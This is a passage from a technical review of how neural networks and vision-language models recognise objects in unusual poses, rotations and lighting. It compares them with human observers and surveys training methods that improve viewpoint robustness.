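Each $\lambda$ is the strength of one frequency in the pattern of similarities around the ring. $\lambda_N$ is the strength of the highest frequency, which switches sign at every step, as the labels do. The angle brackets stand for the average over all frequencies. An error of 0 is a perfect prediction, and an error above 1 means the picture is misclassified.

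The smallest case has four pictures, a 4 and a 7, each upright and upside down. The network trains on three and must label the fourth, the upright 4. Suppose every picture has a similarity of 1 to itself, $c$ to the same digit in the other orientation, and $b$ to the other digit in either orientation. The four strengths are then $1 + 2b + c$, $1 - c$ (twice) and $1 - 2b + c$, and the last is $\lambda_N$. The values of $b$ and $c$ below are invented.

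| Similarity to the other digit, $b$ | Similarity to the same digit turned over, $c$ | Error | Label for the upright 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | wrong |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | barely right |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.46 | right |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | exactly right |

The only change from the first row to the second is that the two digits are less alike, and the only change from the second to the third is that a digit looks more like its turned copy. These changes correspond to the two conditions that Perin and Deny identify for success, which are distinct classes and angles close enough together that neighbouring pictures look similar. The calculation doesn't use the fact that one of the 7s is the other turned over. The network learns nothing about turning itself, and labels the 4 correctly when the 4 happens to resemble the right training pictures.

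In the last row, the architecture treats the two orientations as identical. This happens for shifts of position in a convolutional network that averages its final responses over the whole picture. Perin and Deny prove that such a network has zero error on shifted pictures, while the same network without the averaging has no such guarantee. Madan and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they removed the final pooling step from ResNet-18 and its accuracy on digits in held-out positions fell to chance. For rotated digits, averaging made the errors small but not zero.

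Additional fully seen objects improved transfer in Cooper and colleagues' experiments. This is compatible with the theory that standard networks cannot learn a symmetry from only some of the classes, because the theory covers networks whose measure of similarity stays fixed. A real network's features change during training, and Perin and Deny do not rule out that such a network could learn a symmetry. The shared features proposed by Cooper and colleagues would be a partial way of doing so, as the transfer hardly extended beyond in-plane rotations.

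Even when a network can learn without being given the symmetry, it may need far more data. *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (Waber, Piccolo and colleagues, 2026) studies an idealised problem in which a symmetry links $r$ directions that the network must discover. Networks with the symmetry built in need about the same number of samples as networks trained on examples transformed in every way the symmetry allows. Networks with neither advantage need about $r$ times as many. These results are for random Gaussian inputs, not pictures, and for the first stage of learning, when the network begins to find the right directions.

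### Do invariant units cause the transfer?

If every unit in a layer responded identically to the Thunderbird from the front and from the side, the later layers would produce the same output for both views. Perfect invariance is therefore sufficient for transfer. Real units are only partly invariant, however, so it does not follow that the increases in their invariance scores cause the gains in accuracy.

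Madan and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. More diverse training raised both specialisation and accuracy, but it could have raised each by a different route. Cooper and colleagues conclude that invariance drives the transfer, but their evidence is also correlational. Rotating a picture in-plane preserves its local features, so a unit may respond similarly before and after the rotation because the pictures are similar, and this similarity could also help the network name the object. One of their results supports this reading, because the fully seen objects showed the same difference in invariance between easy and difficult orientations even though the networks named them almost perfectly in both.

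That result also shows that networks can recognise an object in two orientations without much invariance, if training has covered both. To address this problem, Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, blurred, rotated or otherwise altered the training images of some categories but not others, then tested the network on altered images of both groups. A network with invariant units should recognise altered images from both groups, whereas one that processes normal and altered images separately should recognise only those from categories it had seen altered in training.

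When only a few categories had altered training images, the network classified altered images of those categories almost perfectly but did badly on altered images of the others. It had apparently learned to treat the alteration as a sign of those categories. As the number of altered categories grew, invariance and accuracy on the other categories rose together. The effect was strong for blur and other local changes but weak for rotations of 90° or 180°, where accuracy on the other categories improved by only a few points. This is closer to Perin and Deny's prediction than to Cooper and colleagues' results. The difference may be due to the angles, since the aeroplanes appeared in all orientations in between, and the theory also predicts better results when angles are close together.

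Zaidi and colleagues also checked that the units they measured contribute to recognition. Keeping only the units active for a picture did not reduce the network's robustness, while removing those units reduced its accuracy to chance. This shows that recognition depends on the active units, but not that it depends on their invariance.

The best evidence that invariance plays a causal role comes from an experiment that changed it directly. Sakai and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that grows with the difference in late-layer activity between two pictures of the same category. On their photographs of household goods under five kinds of lighting, the penalty raised accuracy on unseen combinations by about 20 points at medium diversity. However, it acts on the whole layer, so it may change more than the invariance of single units. When the penalty or either of two other changes to training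 made units more selective and invariant, accuracy on unseen combinations rose in most trials but not all.

Making a layer's activity more alike across viewing conditions therefore probably improves transfer, at least for lighting. The case that individual specialised units are responsible is weaker, particularly for orientation. A more direct test would remove the most invariant units from one copy of a trained network and equally active but less invariant units from another. If invariance causes the transfer, the first copy should lose more accuracy than the second on unseen orientations, and both should lose about the same amount on the training orientations.

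## Humans and models compared

Testing people and networks on the same pictures shows which views are hard for both and which are hard only for networks. Ghodrati, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2014) did this in *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human*, using rendered cars, animals, motorcycles, ships and aeroplanes that varied in position, size, and rotation in the image plane and in depth. People saw each picture for 25 ms, followed by a patch of noise, called a mask, that cuts short the brain's processing of the picture. The object-recognition models of the time, many inspired by the visual cortex, matched people only when the variation was small. Networks have since overtaken people on standard photographs, so researchers have repeated the comparison.

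### People and networks on 51 objects

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka and colleagues rendered 3D models of 51 objects, such as a cannon, a canoe and a corkscrew, without backgrounds and in 180 random orientations each. They then tested Noisy Student, the most robust network in Abbas and Deny's tests, on the pictures. For each object they kept one upright picture, one rotated picture that Noisy Student classified correctly and one that it misclassified. Noisy Student made no mistakes on six objects, so the final set had 147 pictures, 51 upright and 96 rotated.

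Each picture came with two names, the right one and a wrong one that Noisy Student had ranked highly, so guessing would be right half the time. Half of the 24 participants saw each picture for 40 ms and the other half for 150 ms, followed by half a second of flickering coloured noise and then the two names. Nobody saw the same object in two poses. Afterwards, the participants saw the same pictures again without a time limit and took 2 seconds on average to answer. Five vision networks chose whichever of the two names had the higher score, and seven VLMs received the picture together with both names.

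| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
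| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With unlimited time, people named rotated objects as well as upright ones, while the vision networks' accuracy fell by more than 30 points. The artificial look of the pictures can't explain this drop, because the same networks scored between 91% and 100% on renderings within 10° of upright. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, which is possible because an answer that matched neither name counted as wrong.

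The choice of pictures puts networks at a disadvantage. Nearly half of the rotated pictures were chosen because Noisy Student had misnamed them, and these pictures are harder for other networks too. The five vision networks averaged 54.2% on them, compared with 80.0% on the rotated pictures that Noisy Student had named correctly. Ollikka and colleagues therefore also compared people and networks on only the correctly named pictures. People scored nearly 100% and SWAG, again the best of the five, scored 82%, a smaller but still large gap. In Abbas and Deny's tests, Noisy Student failed on only about 14.5% of unusual poses. If the two groups of pictures were weighted to match that failure rate, the five networks would average about 76% on randomly chosen poses, instead of 67%.

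The control leaves some bias because the wrong name was still one that a network had rated as plausible. All five networks chose "matchstick" over "stretcher", though a person is unlikely to hesitate between the two.

### Do hurried people fail on the same pictures?

When people saw each picture for 40 ms, they recognised rotated objects about as accurately as the vision networks did. If people and networks processed the pictures in a similar way, they should also misidentify the same ones.

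Counting shared errors isn't enough to test this, because some overlap arises by chance. Suppose two observers are each right on 70% of the pictures and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 49% (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong on 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree on 58%. *Error consistency* corrects for this:

$\kappa = \dfrac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{exp}$ is the share expected by chance. If the two agree on 79% of pictures and chance agreement is 58%, the score is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5. A score of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that their errors overlap no more than expected by chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that for equally accurate observers, the score is the share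 of responses one observer would have to copy from the other to produce the same agreement. In the example, an observer who copied half of the responses and gave the rest independently would agree with the other on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58, or 79%, of pictures.

The score is misleading when the two accuracies differ. An observer who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 70% of the time must disagree on at least a quarter of the pictures, so their score can't exceed 0.22 however similar they are. If one of them is always right, the score is 0 whatever the other does. It therefore makes sense to compare the networks with the 40 ms group, whose accuracy was close to theirs, and not with people who had unlimited time.

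Ollikka and colleagues found that the networks' errors matched each other significantly better than they matched people's. The size of the difference is uncertain. The scores aren't independent, because they all come from the same 96 pictures and five networks. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and point out that Ollikka's study gave no confidence intervals. Choosing pictures that had fooled one network also probably made the other networks' errors more alike.

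In *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024) rendered 176 objects from 16 categories at various rotations in depth and showed each image to 15 adults for 200 ms, followed by a mask. People were more accurate than the networks throughout, although both did worst on views from above or below. Error consistency was high between most networks, moderate between people, and low between people and networks. The low consistency between people and networks can't be mostly due to random slips by people, because then people's errors wouldn't have agreed with each other either.

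The low scores between people and networks therefore show that equal accuracy doesn't imply similar processing, even when people are hurried, but they don't show how the processing differs. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on details. The stretcher fits this idea, since its legs resemble matchsticks but its overall shape doesn't. Conversely, most people who saw a jellyfish for 40 ms mistook it for a lampshade, while the networks recognised it, perhaps from the pattern on its body. Both examples were picked after the fact, and a proper test would change the texture of the 3D models while keeping their shape.

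### Why people need more time

The longer viewing time could simply let people gather more evidence. Signals in the brain are noisy, and coarse and fine details reach the cortex at different times, so a longer look gives people more complete and reliable information.

Feedback within the visual cortex is another possibility. Signals travel mostly forwards for roughly the first 80 ms. Later areas then start sending signals back to earlier ones, and a mask disrupts this feedback. The five vision networks have no feedback. They pass each picture through their layers once, in a fixed number of steps, so they can't spend longer on a difficult one.

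With more time, people may also move their eyes from one part of the object to another, and their visual cortex may exchange signals with other regions, such as the frontal lobes. Both processes are thought to begin at least 150 ms after the first glance, so they are unlikely to explain the rise from 69.8% at 40 ms to 88.4% at 150 ms, but they could contribute to the further rise to 98.9%.

The first rise is consistent with feedback, but also with gathering evidence, and the brain may gather evidence through feedback loops. Recognition of upright objects suffered little at 40 ms, so people evidently took in enough of the picture to recognise a familiar view. An unusual view may need more evidence or a different kind of processing. Both possibilities are compatible with recordings from monkey IT cortex, in which decoding across large rotations peaked later than decoding across changes in size.

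The second rise is harder to interpret because more than viewing time changed. With unlimited time, people could also see the two names while they looked at the picture, which they had already seen once. Ollikka and colleagues expect that the earlier glimpse had a negligible effect. The names could have mattered more, since someone who knows that the object is either a stretcher or a matchstick can look for wheels.

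### How did Gemini match people?

The VLMs also had the two names while processing the picture, which may have helped them in the same way. The vision networks scored all 1,000 ImageNet categories without knowing which two were the options. But access to the names can't fully explain Gemini's success, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had them and did no better than the vision networks.

Training data is the more likely explanation, though nobody outside Google can check this. Gemini may have learned from more pictures of objects in odd positions, or even from pictures of these 3D models, which were available online. Changing the prompt made little difference. On the pictures that Noisy Student had misclassified, another wording lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%, and swapping the order of the names had no effect. Testing Gemini on unpublished objects,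 with and without the names, would help distinguish between the explanations.

Gemini's result shows that current methods can produce a model that names these objects as well as people do. Tests from 2026 show that recognising how an object has turned is a different ability, so such a model may lack it.

### Naming an object and matching two pictures of it

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, gave six VLMs pairs of pictures in which the second was a copy of the first, rotated by 90°, 180° or 270° within the image plane. The models had to choose the main object's name from seven options, and all six were right on 100% of the photographs and 94.5% to 97.5% of the sketches. This is weak evidence that they can name rotated objects, because they could identify the object from the unrotated picture in each pair. The 2024 comparison is still the better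 test of naming because it used single pictures of objects rotated in depth.

The models did worse when asked whether rotating the first picture could produce the second. Half of the pairs showed different pictures, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers also tried printed letters and handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare, rotated by 10° to 90°. In a third test, they shrank the characters to between 10% and 90% of their original size and asked whether the two characters were the same.

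| Pair of pictures | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated photographs | 99.5% | 92.7% | 64.6% |
| Rotated sketches | 92.3% | 86.5% | 52.8% |
| Rotated printed letters | 74.3% | 89.3% | 65.8% |
| Rotated characters, 50 scripts | 75.6% | 76.9% | 56.6% |
| Rescaled printed letters | 98.8% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Rescaled characters, 50 scripts | 79.7% | 82.6% | 77.0% |

GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on photographs, and both closed models did far better than Qwen3-VL-30B. Qiu and colleagues conclude that VLMs depend on recognising the content and lack a general understanding of geometry. The size results support this conclusion, since all three models recognised Latin letters at any size but often failed on the mixed scripts. The rotation results are less consistent with it, because GPT-5.2 did no better on printed Latin letters than on the mixed scripts.

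Most of the errors on rotated characters were rejections of true matches, and for some models this was partly due to misinterpreting the task. After two worked examples, GPT-5.2 accepted 85% of the true matches in the Malayalam script, up from 34%, and still rejected 91% of the false ones. The same examples didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Size alone can't explain the difference between scripts for the rescaled characters, but some of the errors may come from lost detail, since a complex character at a tenth of its size has few pixels left. Han and colleagues' participants were over 83% accurate on unfamiliar Korean letters that differed tenfold in size, after seeing each for only 33 ms. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same on the 50 scripts without a time limit, but the characters and the range of sizes were different, so this doesn't establish that the models tolerate changes in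 size as well as people do.

### Matching across in-depth rotation

In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested matching across in-depth rotation with sets of three pictures, two of the same object from different sides and one of a similar object. More than 300 people picked the odd one out. The objects included chairs and tables as well as abstract shapes that nobody could name.

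On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, people scored 78.9% and VGGT, the model that reconstructs scenes from several pictures, scored 83.0%. The difference was not significant. VGGT had no training on the task. It estimates the depth of every pixel and gives each estimate a confidence score, which is higher when two pictures show the same surfaces. The researchers ran each pair of pictures through VGGT and took the picture whose pairs had the lowest scores as the model's choice of odd one out.

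Trials that were harder for VGGT were also harder for people, who were right 92.5% of the time where the model separated the objects most clearly and 63.0% where it separated them least. The number of layers VGGT needed to settle on the right answer predicted people's reaction times. VGGT passes signals only forwards, so human-level matching doesn't strictly require feedback loops, though the model's many layers may serve a similar function.

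DINOv2, which supplies VGGT's first stage, scored only 28.5%. Part of this gap may come from the test, because it compared whole pictures by the similarity of DINOv2's output and ignored any other information that a better comparison could have used. Still, VGGT's success suggests that learning from many views of the same scene effectively teaches this ability.

Vision-language models (VLMs) recognise places from new viewpoints less well than humans do. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapted a clinical test of spatial memory in which the viewer studies a landscape with four peaks and then has to find it among four pictures. Colours and other surface details change between study and test. When the camera direction stayed the same, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 100% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 65%. When the camera moved round by 45° or more, their accuracy fell to 31% and 39%, where chance is 25%. One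 human observer scored 82%.

The landscapes in these trials were very similar to one another. When Frey replaced the wrong answers with landscapes whose peaks were arranged less like those in the correct one, accuracy rose to 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 55% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models therefore captured the layout, but only roughly. The open models hardly improved. Among the Qwen2.5-VL models, going from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters raised accuracy from 30% to 75% when the view stayed the same, but did not raise it when the view changed.

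The study also found that error consistency averaged only 0.05 between models and the human observer, compared with 0.18 between models. This adds little information beyond the difference in accuracy, because error consistency between a model that is right 30% of the time and a person who is right 86% of the time can't exceed about 0.13.

### Estimating an angle

In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 VLMs on photographs of 73 products on a turntable. The products turned only around the vertical axis, so they stayed upright. The table shows three of the models.

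| Task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 97.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 53.1% | 42.0% | 40.7% | 88.9% |
| Which of nine angles is it? | 34.6% | 27.2% | 24.7% | 56.5% |
| Which picture shows the object after a given turn? | 37.5% | 36.5% | 32.8% | 87.2% |

The models could tell that an object had turned but not how far. When asked how far, even GPT-5.4 scored only 20 percentage points above the 33% expected from guessing. People also found exact angles difficult, but they typically confused neighbouring angles such as 30° and 45°. Three open models examined more closely, including Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 0°, 90° or 180° at least 92% of the time, although these were correct for only a third of the pairs. They gave these answers just as often when the researchers removed the pictures, so the preference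 comes mainly from the language part of the model.

The models' internal responses contain some information about the angle. A linear classifier using these responses judged small, medium and large turns better than the models did in their answers. This agrees with the earlier finding that a linear regression can recover the angle of an in-plane rotation from the image encoders of VLMs.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar gap on a different task, counting the blocks of each colour in an object shown from two opposite sides. Qwen3.5-27B got every count right for 3.0% of the objects, while a small network given the same visual information did so for 65.0%. But the small network had been trained on 800 such objects, and Qwen3.5-27B reached 68.6% after training on the same objects. A lack of training on the task therefore explains much of the original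 gap. People scored 93.3%, while the best vision language model without this training scored 7.2%.

### Predicting an unseen view

The task in the last row of the turntable table was to predict how an object would look after a turn and choose the matching picture. People were right 87.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 37.5%, the largest gap among the four tasks. Recognising the object helps least on this task because every option shows the same product.

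Models struggle to predict how something will look after it is rotated, even in-plane, where no new surfaces appear. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine open VLMs what a short string would read after a half-turn, which turns 86 into 98, for example. Qwen3.5-VL-9B read 96% of the strings correctly in both orientations, but predicted only 2% of the turned versions from the originals. The best of the nine, MiniCPM-V-4.5, predicted 6%. The models also did badly when given the string as typed text instead of a picture, so the failure isn't purely visual.

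On pictures whose meaning changes when they are turned upside down, the models correctly predicted 9% to 26% of the upside-down versions without seeing them, and recognised 41% to 59% when shown them. The study didn't include GPT, Gemini or Claude models, which may do better.

*Spatial-IQ* (2026) tested eight models on a mental-rotation task with 90° turns. Claude scored highest, at 40.1%, and GLM lowest, at 3.5%. For people and half of the models, success on this task had little relation to success at counting objects in the same scenes, which suggests that the two tasks draw on different abilities.

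A high naming score is therefore a poor predictor of the other three abilities. A program can label a toppled chair without them, but to pick the chair up it must determine which way it is lying.

### Networks as models of the brain

Neuroscientists often use trained networks to predict how neurons will respond to pictures. They run pictures through a network and fit a weighted sum of one layer's responses to each neuron's firing rate. If the predictions are accurate for new pictures, they conclude that the layer represents pictures in a similar way to the neurons.

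The new pictures usually come from the same collection as those used for fitting. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, tested predictions for pictures that differ systematically from the fitting set. Their dataset, MacaqueITBench, contains the responses of seven monkeys to 8,233 photographs, recorded with 640 electrodes, mostly in IT cortex. They ranked the photographs by a simple property such as contrast or colour saturation, fitted the weights on the lower three quarters and tested the predictions on the top quarter. For comparison, they repeated this with a random quarter held out.

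All eight networks predicted the neurons' responses much less well on the out-of-distribution (OOD) photographs. CLIP did best, keeping 66% of its usual performance on photographs with high colour temperature, and a vision transformer did worst, keeping 20% on highly saturated ones. Performance is the squared correlation between predicted and actual responses, so a correlation of 0.60 would fall to about 0.27 in the worst case. Predictions also tended to get worse as the test photographs differed more from the nearest ones used for fitting.

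These changes are much milder than tipping an object over and of a different kind, and the study did not vary pose, size or the position of the light. It also does not show that the networks themselves respond abnormally to saturated pictures. The researchers refitted only the weights that link the network to the neurons, and those weights may have relied on patterns that held only in the pictures used for fitting. Photographs from the top quarter may also differ less from one another, which would lower the correlation even for a good model.

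A network that predicts IT responses well on ordinary photographs is therefore not yet a good model of IT. To show that it tolerates rotation as the neurons do, researchers would have to fit the weights on upright objects and test the predictions on toppled ones. Comparisons of behaviour have similar problems. Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark, ranks networks partly by how well their errors match people's. When Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in these scores, they found that any network ranked second to tenth could have been second.

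It is also difficult to decide what to measure when comparing networks with the brain. The monkeys in MacaqueITBench saw each photograph for 83 ms, and people who see a rotated object for a similarly short time make many mistakes. A network that copied these early brain responses perfectly might therefore do no better than a person who sees the object only briefly. For robustness to unusual poses, the more demanding standard is the 98.9% accuracy that people reach when they can take their time.

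## Methods that improve robustness

Developers can make a network more robust by changing its training data, training objective or architecture, or by altering the picture before it reaches the network. The methods differ widely in the resources they require and in which changes of viewing condition they cover.

### More varied training images

The most direct remedy is to train on the conditions that ordinary photographs lack. Larger web collections have probably supplied many of them, which may be one reason recent encoders do so much better on ObjectNet, but nobody chose the views in those collections. *Improving Generalization by Mimicking the Human Visual Diet* (Madan, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a training set modelled on what people see as they move about. A web collection typically has one photograph each of a great many places, while a child sees a few rooms from many positions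 and in changing light, with the furniture in its usual surroundings.

The researchers rebuilt 1,288 real indoor scenes as 3D models and rendered them with varied lighting, surface materials and vertical camera angles. They divided the range of each factor into five parts, kept one part for testing, and trained ResNet-18 on one to four of the others, always with the same number of images. They repeated the experiment on turntable photographs of toys, digitally changing colour and texture to imitate new lighting and materials.

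| Unseen condition | Rendered rooms: trained on one part | Rendered rooms: four parts | Toys: one part | Toys: four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85% | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| Material | 64% | 89% | 36% | 96% |
| Viewpoint | 63% | 73% | 46% | 75% |

More variety helped in every case, but the network still misnamed about a quarter of the objects from unseen viewpoints. In the lighting test, the parts differed in the sky outside and in the colour and strength of the indoor lamps, so the 94% result is little evidence of how well the network would cope if a lamp moved to the other side of an object.

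Training on one part with ordinary digital alterations, such as rotation, rescaling and contrast changes, did worse than training on four parts. Substituting variety in one factor for variety in another also usually lowered scores by 10 points or more. A developer who needs robustness to both lighting and viewpoint therefore has to collect or render images that vary in both.

Training on rendered images can help networks recognise objects in photographs. Madan and colleagues designed a network for these scenes and trained it only on varied renderings. It correctly identified 69% of objects in photographs, compared with 51% for the best method trained without this variety. However, the renderings were copies of rooms from the same collection as the test photographs, so photographs of a new building would be a harder test.

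### Does more data produce generalisation?

A network may get better at recognising toppled chairs because it has learned something general about viewpoint, or because its new training set contains toppled chairs. An experiment by Luo and Müller (2025), in *Viewpoint Diversity Improves Convolutional Neural Network Generalization and Robustness*, shows both kinds of improvement. They rendered 1,544 objects from 32 categories and trained four copies of ResNet-18 on 185,000 images each. The camera position was fixed for the first copy, varied within a narrow range for the second and a wide range for the third, and covered all positions for the fourth.

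On viewpoints outside the first three training ranges, accuracy was 15.6% with the fixed camera, 28.9% with the narrow range and 62.2% with the wide one. These gains are generalisation, although widening the range also brought the training views closer to the test views. The fourth network scored 90.3%, but Luo and Müller point out that it has no true OOD test, because its training covered every viewpoint. The last rise of 28 points therefore came from extending the training range to include the test viewpoints. The sizes of the test sets suggest that they showed the same 1,544 objects as the training sets, so it is also unclear how well the networks would recognise new objects from unfamiliar viewpoints.

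Varied training lowered accuracy on familiar views, from 99.3% with the fixed camera to 93.0% with the full range. Luo and Müller report that it also made networks more robust to blur and other image corruptions, but their figures support this only for unfamiliar viewpoints. With mild corruption, the full-range network scored 34.4% from unfamiliar viewpoints and the fixed-camera network 7.6%. On familiar views, the fixed-camera network did better, at 62.7% against 37.1%.

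To measure generalisation, a tester has to keep the same conditions out of every training set and add variety elsewhere, as in the grid experiments. For a model trained on web images, a tester could train one copy without any pictures of overturned cars and another without an equal number of random pictures, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with artistic renditions. If both copies recognise overturned cars equally well, the ability came from other images. If the first copy does much worse, the ability depended on having overturned cars in training. This difference may not matter to a developer who only needs to recognise overturned cars, but it matters for conditions that nobody thought to include in the training data.

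### Longer training, batch normalisation and an invariance penalty

When the missing images are unavailable, a developer can change how the network learns from the ones it has. Sakai and colleagues tested three such changes on their four grids and reported the fullest results in the journal version, *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations* (2022). The grids cover digits in different positions, toy vehicles and rendered cars in different orientations, and household goods under a ceiling light or a white, red, green or blue spotlight. Without any of the changes, accuracy dropped on unseen combinations by at least 20 points at low data diversity (20% to 40% of combinations covered) and by more than 10 points on two of the grids at high diversity (80% to 90%).

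The simplest of the three changes is to train for longer. Accuracy on familiar combinations levelled off within 100 epochs (passes through the training set), which is when most developers would stop. Sakai and colleagues continued to 1,000 epochs, about a week of computing, and in many cases accuracy on unseen combinations kept rising.

Another change concerns batch normalisation, a step that recentres and rescales a layer's responses. During training it uses the average response over the current batch of images. For testing it needs a stored average, which it updates after each batch:

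$v_t = (1-\beta)\,m_t + \beta\,v_{t-1}$

Here $m_t$ is the average for the current batch, $v_t$ the stored average and $\beta$ the momentum. With the common default of 0.99, each batch contributes 1%, so the stored average reflects roughly the last 100 batches, compared with roughly the last ten at a momentum of 0.9. The default was too high in almost all experiments, and tuning the momentum reduced the swings in accuracy on unseen combinations during training.

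The remaining change adds a penalty to the training objective:

$L = L_{class} + \lambda\,\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert$

$L_{class}$ is the usual classification error, $x$ and $x'$ are two training images of the same category, $g$ gives the responses of 512 units in a late layer, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty on the distance between the two images' responses. If the classification error is 0.4, the distance is 3 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the total is 0.7. Training can lower this total by making the network respond more similarly to a car seen from the front and a car seen from the side. The classification error keeps the network from giving identical responses to every picture.

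The penalty raised accuracy on unseen combinations in 11 of 12 cases (four grids at three levels of data diversity), and each of the other two changes did so in 9. The largest gain, 22.2 points, came from longer training at high diversity. The table gives the median accuracy on unseen combinations over five runs for a different network, Wide-ResNet, on small pictures of the rendered cars.

| Training | 20% of combinations covered | 50% covered | 90% covered |
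|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25.4% | 66.9% | 75.9% |
| Longer training | 34.0% | 71.5% | 80.9% |
| Tuned batch normalisation | 30.4% | 71.4% | 78.0% |
| Invariance penalty | 30.9% | 69.8% | 79.9% |

Longer training also beat two existing general-purpose methods for OOD images at every level. But raising coverage from 20% to 50% added over 40 points without changing the training procedure, so obtaining more varied images is the better first step for developers who can do it.

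Combining the methods does not add their gains together. ResNet-18 with all three changes beat the unchanged network in only 5 of the 12 cases. Results also varied a lot between runs. With half of the car combinations covered, accuracy with the penalty ranged from 25.5% to 74.1%. Sakai and colleagues chose the momentum, the penalty weight and the other settings by measuring accuracy on unseen combinations in a separate trial. A developer with no pictures of the unfamiliar condition can't do that, and would have to hold out some known conditions and hope that the best settings for those also suit the unfamiliar one.

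### Training on the worst viewpoints

A search for bad viewpoints can supply training images as well as test images. The method in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* alternates between searching and training, and its objective is

$\min_W \sum_i \max_{p_i} \left[\, \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_i}\,\text{loss}_W(i,v) + \lambda H(p_i) \right]$

where $W$ stands for the network's weights and $p_i$ for a distribution of viewpoints around object $i$. The maximum is a search similar to ViewFool's, but with a mixture of distributions instead of a single one, so it can find several separate regions of bad viewpoints for the same object. The minimum is ordinary training on what the search finds. In practice, it works as follows:

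1. For each object, the program fits a neural radiance field, as ViewFool does.
2. It searches for up to 15 clusters of bad viewpoints per object.
3. It renders pictures from these viewpoints and mixes them with ImageNet photographs, at a ratio of 1 to 32.
4. After each epoch, it repeats the search for one object in each category, since repeating it for all of them would take too long.

Bad viewpoints were similar for objects of the same category, such as different sofas, so the program sometimes renders one object from the bad viewpoints of another in the same category. This gives the network more varied examples. The researchers used 1,000 rendered objects from 100 categories and kept a tenth of them for testing. The table shows accuracy on worst-case views of these test objects.

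| Training images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs only | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Plus renderings from common viewpoints | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Plus renderings from random viewpoints | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| Plus renderings from worst-case viewpoints | 59.6% | 83.1% |

The search added 16 to 26 points over random viewpoints, and accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. The gains on other collections were smaller. ResNet-50 rose from 57.4% to 65.9% on MIRO, which shows objects from many sides, and only from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet. The method covers only camera positions within the limits of the search and does not directly address unfamiliar lighting.

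It also takes a lot of computing time. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) estimates about 400 hours on a graphics processor for ResNet-50 and 1,000 objects, and a large VLM would take too long to be practical. For CLIP and similar models, the paper replaces the rendering loop with a fixed collection of 4.6 million captioned images of about 95,000 objects. Another VLM wrote the captions and had to be given each object's category, because otherwise it described the same object differently from different sides.

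For each object, the program computes a central point among the encoder's outputs for all views and finds the five outputs furthest from it. Training pulls those five towards the centre while the model continues matching pictures to captions. Training changes only 6.6 million of the 151 million parameters in the version of OpenCLIP whose results are shown in the table.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
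| ImageNet-V+ (worst-case renderings) | 37.1% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet-V (ViewFool's renderings) | 54.4% | 61.9% |
| OOD-CV (photographs of unusual poses) | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| MIRO (objects from many sides) | 33.0% | 35.4% |
| ImageNet | 66.5% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 75.8% | 65.0% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 61.0% | 50.3% |

The gain of 22 points on ImageNet-V+ probably overstates the improvement, because the training collection includes renderings of the 1,000 objects from the 2023 work and ImageNet-V+ appears to show the same objects. On photographs of unusual poses, the gain was 6 points. When the researchers put a CLIP encoder tuned this way into the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, the share of captions that named roughly the right object rose from 28.4% to 36.2% on ImageNet-V+ but stayed at 58.6% on the photographs.

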